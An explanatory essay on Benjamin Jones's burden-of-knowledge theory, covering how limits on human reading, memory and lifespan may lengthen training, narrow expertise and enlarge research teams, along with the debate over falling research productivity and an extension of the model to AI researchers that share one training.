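# The burden of knowledge: how limits of human memory and lifespan shape science, and which of them AI shares

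## Human learning limits and the growing stock of knowledge

The burden of knowledge is the rising amount a person must learn before they can add something new to a field. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2005), the economist Benjamin Jones based the idea on the observations that nobody is born at the frontier of knowledge and that the frontier moves. If knowledge accumulates, each generation must learn more than the last to reach the frontier, with the same brain and about the same lifespan. Jones argued that this is why inventors start later, specialize more narrowly and work in larger teams.

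The burden of knowledge argument rests on facts about how humans learn, and AI models learn differently. A model trained on the literature of many fields can draw on the published knowledge of all of them at once. If long training, specialties and teams exist because people learn slowly and forget, a researcher with such broad recall might do without some of them, but it would still need them if they exist for other reasons.

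Jones defines the knowledge frontier of a field as the point beyond which nobody yet knows anything. A researcher has to reach it before contributing. Depth of knowledge, D, is how much a person must learn in a field to reach its frontier, and breadth of expertise, b, is the share of all fields in which one person has done so. Jones draws all knowledge as a circle, with fields such as electronics and biochemistry on different stretches. An expert covers an arc of the circle, b is the arc's share of the whole circle, and the amount the expert has learned is b × D. Someone who can learn only a fixed amount in a lifetime must therefore halve b whenever D doubles. People can also study for longer, and Jones models how they weigh breadth against the effort of learning.

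### Three limits on a human learner

Jones names three limits: people take in information slowly, they can hold only so much of it, and they die.

The rate of intake is the easiest limit to measure. *How many words do we read per minute* (Brysbaert, 2024) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and put the average adult's silent reading of English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. Eight hours of uninterrupted reading at that speed comes to about 114,000 words. Researchers do not seem to be much faster. *Scholarly article seeking, reading, and use* (Tenopir, King and colleagues, 2015) reports a 2012 survey of faculty at five US universities in which respondents spent an average of 32 minutes on an article. At 238 words a minute, that is about 7,600 words, a plausible length for a whole paper. Reading speed is an optimistic measure of intake because understanding can take much longer than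 reading. A page of mathematics, for example, can take a day to understand.

Memory is harder to reduce to one number, because psychologists have not found a point at which a person's long-term memory is full, though they can measure forgetting. In experiments published in 1885, Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and timed how long he took to learn them again. Relearning took about a third less time than the original learning after a day, and about a fifth less after a month. People retain meaningful material far better than nonsense syllables, but a researcher who stops using a subject does lose it, and keeping it up takes time away from learning anything else. Working memory, the amount a person can think about at one moment, is more tightly limited, and *Less is More* (2025) traces this limit to the small amount of energy the brain has to run on.

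The ages in the survey by Tenopir and colleagues give a rough estimate of the length of a research career. Of the 573 people who stated their age, 6.6% were under 30, 17.8% were over 60, and about a quarter were in each of the three decades in between. If universities hire at a steady rate and people stay, a quarter of the staff in each decade implies a working life of about forty years. This estimate is generous, since many people leave research early. It is also uncertain, because fewer than 8% of the faculty at those universities answered the survey.

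The respondents reported reading 20.66 articles a month. At that rate, they would read just under 10,000 in forty years.

### Why each generation has to start again

Jones distinguishes physical stocks, which change hands easily as property, from what economists call human capital, the knowledge and skill that people carry in their heads. A chemist cannot leave an heir her knowledge of chemistry the way a factory owner can leave a working factory. Each new person has to build up human capital from nothing, under the same three limits. Isaac Newton wrote to Robert Hooke in 1676 that if he had seen further, it was by standing on the shoulders of giants. Jones replies that one must first climb up the giants' backs, and the climb gets harder as the body of knowledge grows.

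Books preserve knowledge after their authors die, but people have to read them, at 238 words a minute, before they can use that knowledge in research. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, the psychologist Thomas Griffiths (2020) counts limited time, computation and communication among the basic conditions of human thought. Communication is limited because people cannot copy what is in one head into another. A trained AI model's knowledge, by contrast, is stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file has all of it.

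The amount people must learn does not have to grow, though. A biologist can use a microscope without being able to derive the optics, because some knowledge is built into the instrument. Ideas also get simpler over time. Copernicus's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun was shocking in 1543, and children now learn it in elementary school, as the radio station WCAI points out in its account of Jones's work. Jones allows that new ideas may replace or simplify old ones, as in the "paradigm shifts" that the historian Thomas Kuhn described, and then D falls even as knowledge advances. Whether the burden is actually rising is therefore an empirical question.

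### How fast the literature grows

The growth of knowledge is most visible in the number of papers. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Mutz and Haunschild, 2020) estimates that the scientific literature grows by 4.10% a year, doubling every 17.3 years. Recent growth has been slightly faster. The world published 2.19 million science and engineering articles in 2014 and 3.53 million in 2024, according to *Discovery* (2026), a report by NCSES, the US government's statistics centre for science and engineering.

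Reading has grown much more slowly than the literature. US faculty read an average of 150 articles a year in 1977 and 252 in 2012, according to Copyright Clearance Center's *Scholarly Reading*. That is a rise of two thirds over 35 years, in which a literature growing at 4.10% a year would have quadrupled. The rise may also have stopped. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Scientists Reading Less* (2014) reports that the journal *Nature* announced a fall in scientists' reading and then had to correct itself. Scientists and social scientists read about 264 articles in 2012, statistically no different from 2005. For years researchers had read more articles by spending less time on each. Tenopir and colleagues doubted that this could continue unless "reading" came to include reading by machines.

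Researchers have since begun using AI to help write papers as well. The preprint server arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, so the first doubling took about eight years and the second took two. Kat Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's announcement of a new limit on submissions per author, cites AI tools as part of the reason. The limit took effect on October 1, but arXiv still received 42,000 new papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

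### One field against one reader

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 258,000 English-language computer science papers on AI published in 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013. Someone who did nothing but read for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, at the 32 minutes per article that US faculty report, would get through 3,750 papers a year. A working academic reads 20.66 a month, or about 248 a year. The table shows how long each would need to read the AI papers published in 2024 alone.

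| Topic | Papers in 2024 | Years of full-time reading | Years at an academic's usual pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 257,890 | 69 | 1,040 |
| Machine learning | 195,890 | 52 | 790 |
| Natural language processing | 52,990 | 14 | 214 |
| Robotics | 5,010 | 1.3 | 20 |

The topics overlap because one paper can carry several labels. But even robotics, the smallest topic in the count, had more papers that year than a person could read in a year of doing nothing else.

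That leaves out everything from earlier years. Fraser (2010), in *On the impossibility of being expert*, calculated the backlog for echocardiography, the medical subspecialty of imaging the heart by ultrasound. An imaginary recruit reads five papers an hour and so 10,000 a year, far faster than the faculty in the survey. Reading the existing papers takes 11 years and 124 days. By then at least 82,142 more have come out, which take another eight years to read, and so on. The recruit catches up after 408,049 papers and nearly 41 years, by which time they are due to retire. Fraser assumed that the number of papers published each year would stop growing.

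Fraser also calculated how much two colleagues' reading would overlap. If two specialists in cardiac imaging each read one paper every working day, or 250 a year, picked at random from the year's output in their subspecialty, they will typically have read 28 of the same papers, or 1.3% of that output. The true overlap must be larger, because specialists don't pick at random and everybody reads the famous papers. Still, two people with the same job title may have read quite different literatures.

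An obvious objection to this arithmetic is that nobody needs to read everything. Fraser concedes that papers differ in value. In the survey by Tenopir and colleagues, three quarters of respondents already knew the information in the last article they had read. NCSES warns that paper mills, which sell authorship of fraudulent articles, inflate the counts. The recent jump at arXiv may be due more to faster writing than to faster discovery. A paper that repeats what people already know does not increase D.

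Staša Milojević, in *Quantifying the “cognitive extent” of science*, tried to measure the range of ideas in the literature separately from the number of papers. Milojević took batches of 10,000 phrases, such as "scanning tunnelling microscopy", from the titles of about 3,000 papers and counted how many were different. A higher count indicates a wider range of ideas. Between 1900 and 2020 the number of papers grew roughly exponentially, but this count grew only linearly, slowing from 2004 and stalling in some years. The range of ideas was still expanding in physics, astronomy and biology, but had been shrinking in medicine since about 2009.

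So the number of papers overstates how fast the burden grows, probably by a lot, but the burden may still be growing. Milojević's measure is calculated separately for each batch, so it shows how varied one year's papers are, while a newcomer has to learn what has accumulated over many years. A field could score the same every year even if its concepts changed completely and each new set built on the one before. Counting papers or phrases can't establish how much a newcomer has to know, which is one reason Jones studied inventors' ages, range and teams.

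### Telling a workaround from a feature that would last

Scholars noticed specialization in science long before anyone measured it. Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that philosophy, which then included natural science, had divided into branches like any other trade, and that each person grew more expert in their own branch as a result. Max Weber said in his lecture *Science as a Vocation* (1917) that science had entered a stage of specialization that it would never leave.

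Smith argues that people specialize because practice makes them better and more gets done, which could hold even for a worker with a perfect memory. Jones argues instead that they specialize because they cannot learn everything. Both accounts fit the same history, but they lead to different predictions about what happens once the limit on learning is gone.

A workaround, in what follows, is a feature of science that exists because of a human limit and would lose its purpose if the limit were lifted. Four questions help to identify one:

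1. Which limit would explain it?
2. Does it grow where the limit binds harder?
3. Does it shrink when the limit is eased?
4. Does it serve any other purpose?

Printed tables of logarithms pass all four tests. People multiply slowly and make mistakes, and the tables let them add instead. Navigators, astronomers and engineers relied on them most because they had the most multiplying to do. When pocket calculators arrived in the 1970s, the tables went out of use because they had no other purpose. The laboratory notebook is a mixed case. It makes up for forgetting, but it also lets other people check the work and settle disputes over who found something first, so a chemist who forgot nothing would still have to keep one.

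The second question is the easiest for economists to test with old data, by comparing deep fields with shallow ones or one decade with another. But these comparisons can mislead. Research may be getting harder because the easiest discoveries have already been made, which economists call fishing out, and that could make teams grow over the same decades in which the burden of knowledge was rising. The third question gives better evidence when somebody has eased a limit without changing the rest of science, but this seldom happens. Even then the answer can come late, because universities, journals and funders have built their rules around departments and degrees, and those rules can preserve a feature of science for years after it has lost its purpose.

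The fourth question is the most open to argument, because a habit that began as a way round a limit may be useful in itself. Griffiths argues that the human ability to break problems into parts comes from the limits on human minds, but a programmer with a very fast computer still breaks a large program into parts, if only to find the faults in it. *Less is More* goes further and treats the brain's small capacity as a design principle that favours simple solutions. On that view, some habits that come from limited memory would be useful even without the limit.

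## Jones's model of breadth against the cost of learning

In Jones's model, people choose a career once, at birth. They can take a production job, which needs no training, or become innovators, who make their living by licensing ideas to firms. Innovators must first learn an arc of the circle of knowledge, and they choose its position and width. Those in a crowded spot partly duplicate one another's work and earn less, so innovators end up spread evenly around the circle. They choose the width by weighing the cost of learning a wider arc against the extra income it would bring.

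### What breadth costs and what it earns

An innovator with breadth b has to learn b × D, at a cost of

E = (bD)^ε

where ε (epsilon) sets how steeply the cost climbs. If ε is 2, learning twice as much costs four times as much.

In Jones's model, an innovator's productivity is proportional to b^β, where b is the breadth of their knowledge. Jones reasons that people who know more facts, theories and methods have more to build new ideas from. If β is 1, doubling b doubles what an innovator produces, and if β is 0.5, doubling b adds about 41%.

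Income also depends on things that innovators cannot choose, such as the state of technology, the size of the market and the number of rivals. Let V stand for all of these together, so that V is what someone who covered the whole circle would earn in a lifetime. An innovator who covers b keeps

U = V b^β − (bD)^ε

after paying for the learning. The best b is the point where a little more breadth would add exactly as much to cost as to income. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by b gives

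βV b^β = εE

Innovators therefore spend a fixed fraction of their earnings, β/ε, on learning, however deep knowledge is. The ratio of what they spend on learning to what they keep, E/U, is β/(ε − β). The 2005 working paper prints this ratio upside down, but the correct form follows from the paper's first-order condition.

If β = 1, ε = 2, V = 1 and D = 1, the best breadth b is 0.5. The innovator then earns 0.5, spends 0.25 on learning and keeps 0.25. At a breadth of 0.4 or 0.6, they would keep 0.24.

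### Why deeper fields do not mean longer training

Suppose there are many circles, one for each broad area of technology, and D doubles in one of them. If V stayed at 1, innovators there would cut b from 1/2 to 1/8 and keep only 0.0625, a quarter of what they could keep in the other circles.

New innovators would then avoid the area. With fewer people in it, those who remain duplicate each other's work less, so V rises until the area pays as well as the others, which happens at V = 2. The best b is now 1/4, and the innovator again earns 0.5, spends 0.25 and keeps 0.25. They learn b × D = 1/4 × 2 = 0.5, the same amount as before the area got deeper.

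So innovators in the deeper area halve their breadth and train for no longer than anyone else. This is the least intuitive result in the model, since a chemist has more to learn than a toymaker and one would expect the chemist to study for longer. The result depends on people choosing their field by what it pays. If people went into chemistry because they loved the subject and stayed when it paid badly, the length of training could differ between fields.

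### When expertise narrows

Incomes grow at the same rate as the economy's productivity, g. Innovators spend a constant fraction of their income on learning, so this spending, E, also grows at g. Since E = (bD)^ε, the amount they learn, b × D, grows at g/ε.

Depth grows too. Jones writes D = X^δ, where X is productivity and δ (delta) sets how fast depth grows along with it, so D grows at δg. Breadth takes up the difference:

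growth of b = g/ε − δg = −(δ − 1/ε)g

Expertise narrows if and only if δ is greater than 1/ε. With ε = 2 and productivity growing by 2% a year, people learn 1% more each year. If δ is 1, depth grows by 2% a year, so breadth (b) shrinks by about 1% a year and halves in about 70 years. If δ is 0.5, depth grows by 1% a year and breadth stays the same. If δ is 0.25, the burden of knowledge still rises, but the amount people learn rises faster, so innovators become broader.

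Longer training alone is therefore weak evidence of a rising burden. Jones's innovators train for longer as they get richer, because a growing market makes education more profitable, and this would happen even if D were falling. Longer training combined with narrower expertise is stronger evidence, because if D had stayed the same, researchers who covered less of the circle would also have learned less. If they learn 10% more than their predecessors but cover 20% less of the circle, D must have risen by 37.5%, since 1.1/0.8 = 1.375. This inference assumes that researchers learn as much in a year of training as they used to.

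### Ideas that need more than one expert

Once trained, innovators get ideas at random moments. Each idea needs expertise over some breadth k of the circle, starting from the innovator's own position. The innovator can carry out the idea alone if k is no larger than b, and otherwise needs teammates who cover the rest.

Jones illustrates this with the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and worked out the theory with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip design. The project fell behind until Federico Faggin, who knew how, joined it.

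All innovators of the same generation choose the same b, so the smallest team that can carry out an idea has k/b members, rounded up. Suppose that every k from 0 to 1 is equally likely. An innovator with b = 1/4 can carry out a quarter of their ideas alone and needs a team of two for another quarter, three for the next and four for the last, so the average team has 2.5 members. In general, if b = 1/n, the average team has (n + 1)/2 members.

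| Breadth b | Share of ideas one person can carry out | Largest team | Average team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 1/10 | 1/10 | 10 | 5.5 |

Narrow experts may also have narrower ideas, in which case they would need fewer teammates than the table suggests. Jones models this in an appendix by letting k range only up to b^α, where α (alpha) sets how much an innovator's ideas narrow along with their expertise. With α = 1/2, cutting b from 1/4 to 1/16 raises the average team from 1.5 to 2.5. With α = 1, nobody has an idea broader than their expertise, so everyone works alone however narrow they are. Teams therefore grow as expertise narrows only if people can still have ideas that extend beyond what they know.

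### The six predictions

Jones draws three predictions about change over time and three about differences between fields:

1. Training gets longer with each generation.
2. Expertise narrows if δ is greater than 1/ε.
3. Teams grow under the same condition.
4. Expertise is narrower in fields where knowledge is deeper.
5. Teams are larger in those fields.
6. Training is equally long in all fields.

Predictions 3 and 5 follow from 2 and 4 because team size depends on breadth, so the six predictions are not all independent tests. The sixth is the most informative because it distinguishes Jones's model from a simpler theory in which people study until they have mastered their field. That theory would also predict longer training and more specialization as knowledge grows, but unlike Jones's model, it would predict longer training in deep fields.

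Jones found US patent records consistent with all six. The version Jones published in 2009, however, presents the findings first and then the model to explain them. The findings are therefore better read as facts that a single model can explain than as predictions that came true.

### What narrowing does to growth

For productivity to grow at a steady rate, the total improvement that innovators make each year has to grow at that rate too. Their number grows with the population, at a rate p. How much each of them contributes also changes. Advancing technology changes it by χg, where χ (chi) is positive if existing knowledge makes further research easier and negative if it makes it harder. Crowding reduces it by σp, where σ (sigma) measures how much innovators duplicate each other's work. Changes in breadth add β times the growth of b, which is negative when expertise narrows. Adding all this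 up and solving for g gives Jones's growth equation:

g = (1 − σ)p / (1 − χ + β(δ − 1/ε))

The last term in the denominator is the burden of knowledge. It is zero when breadth is constant and positive when expertise narrows. The table shows three cases with β = 1, ε = 2, σ = 0.25 and a population growing by 2% a year. These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates.

| Case | χ | δ | Productivity growth per year | Change in breadth per year |
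|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth constant | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.0% | none |
| Expertise narrows | 0.25 | 1 | 1.2% | −0.6% |
| Fishing out | −0.25 | 0.5 | 1.2% | none |

Narrowing expertise cuts growth from 2% to 1.2%. The population, and with it the number of innovators, would have to grow by 3.3% a year to bring growth back to 2% while expertise continued to narrow.

Fishing out corresponds to a negative χ. In this example it lowers growth by just as much, so an economist who saw only growth and the number of researchers could not tell the last two cases apart. But fishing out does not change breadth or team size, which is why Jones looked for evidence in the careers of individual inventors.

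### When one researcher can learn everything

The formula for the best breadth is

b = (βV / (εD^ε))^(1/(ε − β))

and it can come out greater than 1. In the first example, with β = 1, ε = 2 and V = 1, it does so whenever D is below about 0.71. Nobody can cover more than the whole circle, so innovators stop at b = 1, having learned everything there is to know. The same thing happens at any depth if ε is smaller than β, because the returns to breadth then climb faster than the cost, and an innovator who finds it worth learning anything finds it worth learning everything.

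At b = 1, no idea is too broad for one person, and teams disappear. This is the world of the Renaissance man in Jones's title. Jones sets this case aside as less interesting. That is reasonable in a model of human inventors, but an AI researcher with broad recall might come close to the b = 1 case.

In Jones's model, each innovator bears the cost of their own education. Suppose instead, in an extension that is not in Jones's paper, that N copies of one researcher share a single course of learning, as copies of a trained AI model do. Each copy then bears a cost of (bD)^ε/N. If V stays fixed for each copy, the best breadth is N^(1/(ε − β)) times that of a single researcher, up to a maximum of 1.

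With β = 1 and ε = 2, breadth grows in proportion to N. A human researcher with b = 1/10 works in teams of 5.5 on average. Ten copies sharing one education would each cover the whole circle and work alone. If ε were 3, covering the circle would take a hundred copies.

Holding V fixed is generous, because copies that know the same things may well have the same ideas, and duplication lowers what each copy earns. Suppose instead that researchers keep entering until each copy keeps no more than a single researcher did before. Breadth then grows only as N^(1/ε), and with ε = 2 it again takes a hundred copies to raise b from 1/10 to 1. A company can run thousands of copies of an AI model at once, so b would reach 1 on either assumption. But an AI system may still be unable to learn all of D, because some of it is tacit knowledge, skill that people use but have not written down, and sharing the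 cost of reading among many copies doesn't help with that.

If b did reach 1 and stay there, the burden would drop out of the growth equation. Long-run growth would return to 2% in the table's second case. In the third, it would stay at 1.2%, because reading everything does not replace the ideas that earlier researchers have already found.

### What the model leaves out

In Jones's model, an innovator with an idea finds the right people instantly, and they help without pay. Narrowing therefore slows growth only through b^β, because individuals have less knowledge to build on. Real teams lose time and make errors when they divide one piece of work among several workers. Jones notes that if teams were costly to assemble, narrow experts would abandon more of their broad ideas, so breadth would be worth more than it is in the model.

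Innovators in Jones's model also never forget what they have learned. They bear the cost of education once, at the start, and keep the same breadth until they die, even though the frontier keeps moving. Researchers who had to relearn old material and keep up with new work would face a further cost of breadth every year, and would choose less of it. The model therefore attributes all narrowing to the cost of learning material the first time and leaves out the limit on memory.

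Learning takes no time in the main version, where E is a cost in money or effort. A second version in the appendix adds a period of study before the first earnings. This period lengthens by the same number of years each time the amount learned doubles. The predictions still hold, but each generation spends less of its life doing research, which further reduces growth.

### Does knowledge pile up?

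Critics of the burden of knowledge idea argue that new theories often replace old ones instead of adding to them, so chemists, for example, do not have to learn alchemy. By the fifteenth century, astronomers had spent generations refining an Earth-centred system in which planets moved on circles whose centres moved along larger circles, and learning it well enough to improve it took years. Later astronomers could work on Copernicus's Sun-centred system without mastering the old one.

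In Jones's equations, enough replacement makes δ zero or negative. With δ = 0, ε = 2 and productivity growing by 2% a year, people would still learn 1% more each year, but all of the increase would go into breadth, so researchers would become broader and teams would shrink. Inventors have instead become narrower and formed larger teams. If the model is right, replacement has not kept up with accumulation, at least in the fields where people take out patents.

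The astronomical example is also weaker than it looks. Copernicus had to master the Earth-centred system to propose something better, so only later generations had less to learn. And many old theories are still taught after better ones appear. Physics students still begin with Newton, a century after Einstein, because Newton's mechanics is simpler and accurate enough for most purposes.

The critics have a better argument, which is that the trends have another cause. Funders who prefer safe projects and established researchers could produce an older, more specialized workforce in larger groups, even if D didn't change. Universities with more applicants than posts could do the same by adding hurdles. This may well explain part of the change in academic science. It explains the trends among inventors less well, because Jones found the same trends in companies as well as in government and other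 research settings.

### Fishing out and the fall in research productivity

The best-known evidence that research is getting harder comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* This Jones is Charles Jones, another growth economist. They define research productivity as the growth rate of the economy, or of something narrower such as crop yields, divided by the number of researchers working on it. To estimate the number of researchers in the whole US economy, they divided spending on research and other intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired.

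By this measure, US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has fallen by a little under half. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in narrower areas. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, the pace known as Moore's Law, came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year in improving seed yields, and at a similar rate in reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease.

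These figures depend on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues measure improvements in percentages, so an idea that adds two bushels to a field yielding 50 counts for four times as much as one that adds two bushels to a field yielding 200. If researchers made the same absolute gain every year, their productivity would fall by this measure. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

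It also doesn't show why growth has become harder. A rising burden and fishing out would both lower the ratio, as in the table above, and Bloom and colleagues describe Benjamin Jones's findings as complementary to their own. Jones did try to connect one aggregate trend to the burden specifically. Patents per US research worker had fallen by about 50% since 1975, and Jones suggested that the extra workers had gone into bigger teams. But if US team size grew by 17% per decade for 25 years, that alone would lower patents per inventor by only about a third. Fishing out could explain some of the remaining fall, and Jones does not rule it out.

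*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), the main reply to Bloom and colleagues, questions whether ideas have become scarcer. It splits the path from research to growth into two steps, from research spending to patents and from patents to growth. It links patents to census records from 1977 to 2021 for all private US firms with employees.

On the first step, from research spending to patents, Fort and colleagues found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending had risen. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10% could expect about 2.6% more patents, and by the 2010s about 4.8% more. On the second step, from patents to growth, firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link had not weakened. But the growth common to all patenting firms, after allowing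 for their patents, size and age, had declined since the early 1990s. Fort and colleagues suggest that ideas may be spreading less from one firm to another.

Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, because firms leave many ideas unpatented, and those may have become harder to find. A simple decline in patent quality is less likely. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an account of the 2025 version of the study, reports that the number of breakthrough patents per research dollar had tripled since 1977. It counts a patent as a breakthrough if its wording differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones. The average patent's stock market value had fallen over the same period, which Asterisk takes as a sign that markets have become worse at rewarding new technology.

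The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Fort and colleagues note that more patents need not mean faster growth in the stock of patents. A firm with 100 patents that adds ten in a year increases its stock by 10%. If it later has 1,000 and adds 20 in a year, it is producing twice as many, but its stock grows by only 2%. So ideas may be as easy to find as ever while exponential growth gets harder to sustain.

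Fort and colleagues' results weaken part of the case for the burden of knowledge. Jones offered the model partly to explain the fall in patents per researcher. Fort and colleagues found a similar fall among companies listed on the stock market, but a rise among all firms taken together. If the typical research dollar now buys more patents, then either narrower expertise reduces output less than Jones feared, or better tools and knowledge (a positive χ) have made up for it. Fort and colleagues did not study individual inventors' training, breadth or teams, so their results leave those findings unchanged.

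Average research productivity can also fall without a burden of knowledge or fishing out. In work that Fort and colleagues cite, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) show that it falls when research expands and draws in people who would once have chosen other jobs. This effect lasts only as long as the expansion does.

These explanations lead to different expectations of AI systems as researchers. If knowledge has become too much for one person to learn, broad recall removes the obstacle. If the easy discoveries are gone, AI systems are left with the same hard ones as people, and their main advantage is that there can be a great many of them. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where Fort's co-author Nathan Goldschlag works, argues that even millions of AI researchers might not bring a productivity boom if the obstacle is how ideas spread between firms.

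## Why researchers start later, and what is lost when they die

If each generation has more to learn, inventors should be older when they make their first invention. Patents do not give an inventor's date of birth, so Jones looked it up on AnyBirthday.com, a website with the birth dates of 135 million Americans, searchable by name and zip code. The site produced a unique match for 56,281 of the 224,152 inventors with a zip code on a patent.

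These people made up about 7.5% of US inventors and were not a random sample. A patent listed an inventor's zip code only if the inventor still owned the patent when it was granted, and most inventors sign their rights over to a company before then. The sample therefore overrepresents people who had worked independently at least once. This bias may not matter much, because their other patents went to companies about as often as the average US inventor's did, and the trend in age stayed the same when Jones controlled for ownership and team size.

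Jones found that inventors' average age at first invention rose by about 0.6 years per decade. It rose in 29 of 36 fields, although the rise was statistically significant in only 12. The patent data include inventors' names only from 1975, so someone who first appears in 1976 may have held patents for years. To be fairly sure of identifying first inventions, Jones counted only the 6,541 inventors who first appeared in 1985 or later and were between 25 and 35 at the time.

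The average age at first patent differed very little between fields and was about 29 in 30 of the 36, in line with the model's prediction of equal training across fields. Jones also compared patents by how many earlier patents they cite, directly or through other patents. Inventors whose first patents had much higher counts were at most about a month older.

The age limits produce some of this agreement by excluding late starters who might have made the fields differ. Many people start late, and Brandeis University's *The age of invention* reports that 22% of people filing their first patent were over 50.

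The trend Jones found may also have reversed since his study. Kaltenberg, Jaffe and Lachman (2021), in *Invention and the Life Course*, used online directories to find the ages of about 1.5 million inventors with patents granted between 1976 and 2018. Among inventors with more than one patent, the age at first patent was lower in the most recent decade than in the one before. The paper suggests that the patent office may have lowered its standards, or that bigger teams have made it easier for young inventors to get their names on a patent. If teams are the reason, a first patent has become a poor sign that someone has finished training. Jones's data stop in 1999, so both findings could be right for their own periods.

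### A century of great discoveries

In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones (2008) followed the trend over a much longer time, among 544 Nobel Prize winners in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics and 286 inventors whose work appears in almanacs of the twentieth century's major technologies. Jones recorded how old the laureates were when they did the work, not when they received the prize. In both groups the average age rose by five or six years over the century, and by about eight after allowing for changes in the mix of fields and countries of birth. Only 7% of the people were in both groups, so the two results are nearly independent.

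An ageing population could produce the same trend. If a country has more 50-year-old scientists and fewer 25-year-olds, more of its discoveries will come from 50-year-olds even if nothing about research has changed. To separate the two effects, Jones wrote the probability that a discovery comes from someone of age a as

Pr(a) = p(a)x(a) / Σ p(a)x(a)

where p(a) is the share of the population who are that age, x(a) is how likely each of them is to make a great discovery, relative to people of other ages, and the sum runs over all ages. If there are half as many 25-year-olds as 50-year-olds but each is twice as likely to make a discovery, the two groups will make equal numbers. The US census supplies p(a), so Jones could estimate x(a) from the ages of the American innovators.

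Population ageing accounted for about three of the eight years, and changes in x(a) for the other five. Nearly all of those changes were at the start of careers. The estimated age at which great innovators became active rose from 23 in 1900 to 31 in 2000, while their prospects after middle age hardly changed. Jones calculates that starting later without finishing later cut an innovator's lifetime potential by 30%. However, he estimated the starting ages by fitting a curve to the ages at which innovators made their discoveries, not from records of when they began research. He did have records of when laureates completed their highest degree, and that age rose by only about four years.

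### Why physicists were young in the 1920s

In *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, Jones and Weinberg (2011) later dated the prize-winning work of 525 Nobel laureates and compared the three science prizes.

| Field | Average age, work before 1905 | Average age, work after 1985 | Rise in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 36.9 | 50.3 | 13.4 |
| Chemistry | 36.1 | 46.3 | 10.2 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 45.0 | 7.4 |

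Few prizes fall in either period, so these figures are rough. The standard error on the rise in physics is 3.8 years. But all three rises are much larger than the differences between fields, which are at most three years over the whole century.

The age at which physicists did prize-winning work fell in the early 20th century and then rose. Before 1905, people under 40 did 60% of this work. The share done by age 40 peaked at 78% in 1934 and had fallen to 19% by 2000. The share done by age 30 peaked at 31% in 1923. Both peaks came while physicists were working out quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the scale of atoms. Werner Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral exams at 21 because he knew so little classical electromagnetism. Two years later he produced one of the first complete versions of quantum mechanics.

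Heisenberg could do this because much of the old physics was no longer necessary. In Jones's model, this is a fall in D, the depth of knowledge. Physicists also earned their doctorates younger in the same period, and the most-cited physics papers drew on unusually recent work, which fits this reading. Jones and Weinberg found that individual physicists also shifted towards recent work during their careers, so newcomers were not the only ones ignoring the older literature.

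The growth of theory also explains part of the dip. Theorists were on average 4.4 years younger than other laureates when they did their prize-winning work, and theory's share of prize-winning work in physics peaked at 46% in 1933. But the dip also appears when theorists and experimenters are counted separately. Quantum mechanics may also have opened up a supply of easy discoveries, the reverse of fishing out. Older physicists could have made those discoveries too, however, so the new supply would favour the young only if knowing the old physics had stopped being an advantage.

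Longer training delays discovery less than one might expect from the burden argument. Among laureates, each extra year before the highest degree was associated with a delay of only 0.3 years in the prize-winning work. At that rate, the four-year rise in the age at the highest degree would delay discoveries by little more than a year. The date of the degree misses some training, since researchers keep learning in postdoctoral posts and at work. Even so, formal education explains only a small part of the rise in the age at discovery.

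### Could training have lengthened for other reasons?

People who expect to live longer have more years to benefit from an education, so they might study longer even if the frontier of knowledge had not advanced. Jones doubts that this explains much of the later start, because ten-year-olds in 1900 could already expect to live past 60, and great discoveries are rare after that age.

Competition for jobs is a more serious alternative explanation for why researchers start later. As more people earn doctorates, the degree distinguishes each of them less, and employers start to ask for postdoctoral experience and publications as well. *The Burden of Knowledge and the Changing Landscape of Innovation* (Westover, 2026) cites as evidence that US doctorates take much longer than European ones in many fields, although both lead to the same research frontier. Some of that gap arises because many European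 students take a separate master's degree first, which isn't counted as part of the doctorate. The rest suggests that universities' rules partly determine how long training takes. It is weaker evidence about why training has lengthened, since a country's doctorates can be long for one reason and get longer for another.

The two world wars provide a partial test of whether the training itself matters. Jones identified laureates who were between their undergraduate and graduate degrees when war broke out in 1914 or 1939. They finished their doctorates about two years later than other laureates, so they seem to have made up the lost training instead of skipping it. But that would also happen if the doctorate were only a credential they needed for a research career. The timing of their discoveries is more informative, but it differs between the wars. Laureates caught by the Second World War did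 their prize-winning work two to three years late, while those caught by the First showed little delay.

Funding rules may matter a good deal in laboratory biology, where few people can work without a grant, but they are unlikely to be the general reason scientists start later. The age at which US researchers first get support from the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research, has risen over recent decades. If funders want a track record, scientists may spend longer as assistants in other people's laboratories, even if they are ready to lead. But prize-winning economists have also become older, as Jones points out, and they have little need of large grants. Inventors' ages rose in companies too, where research does not usually depend on grants.

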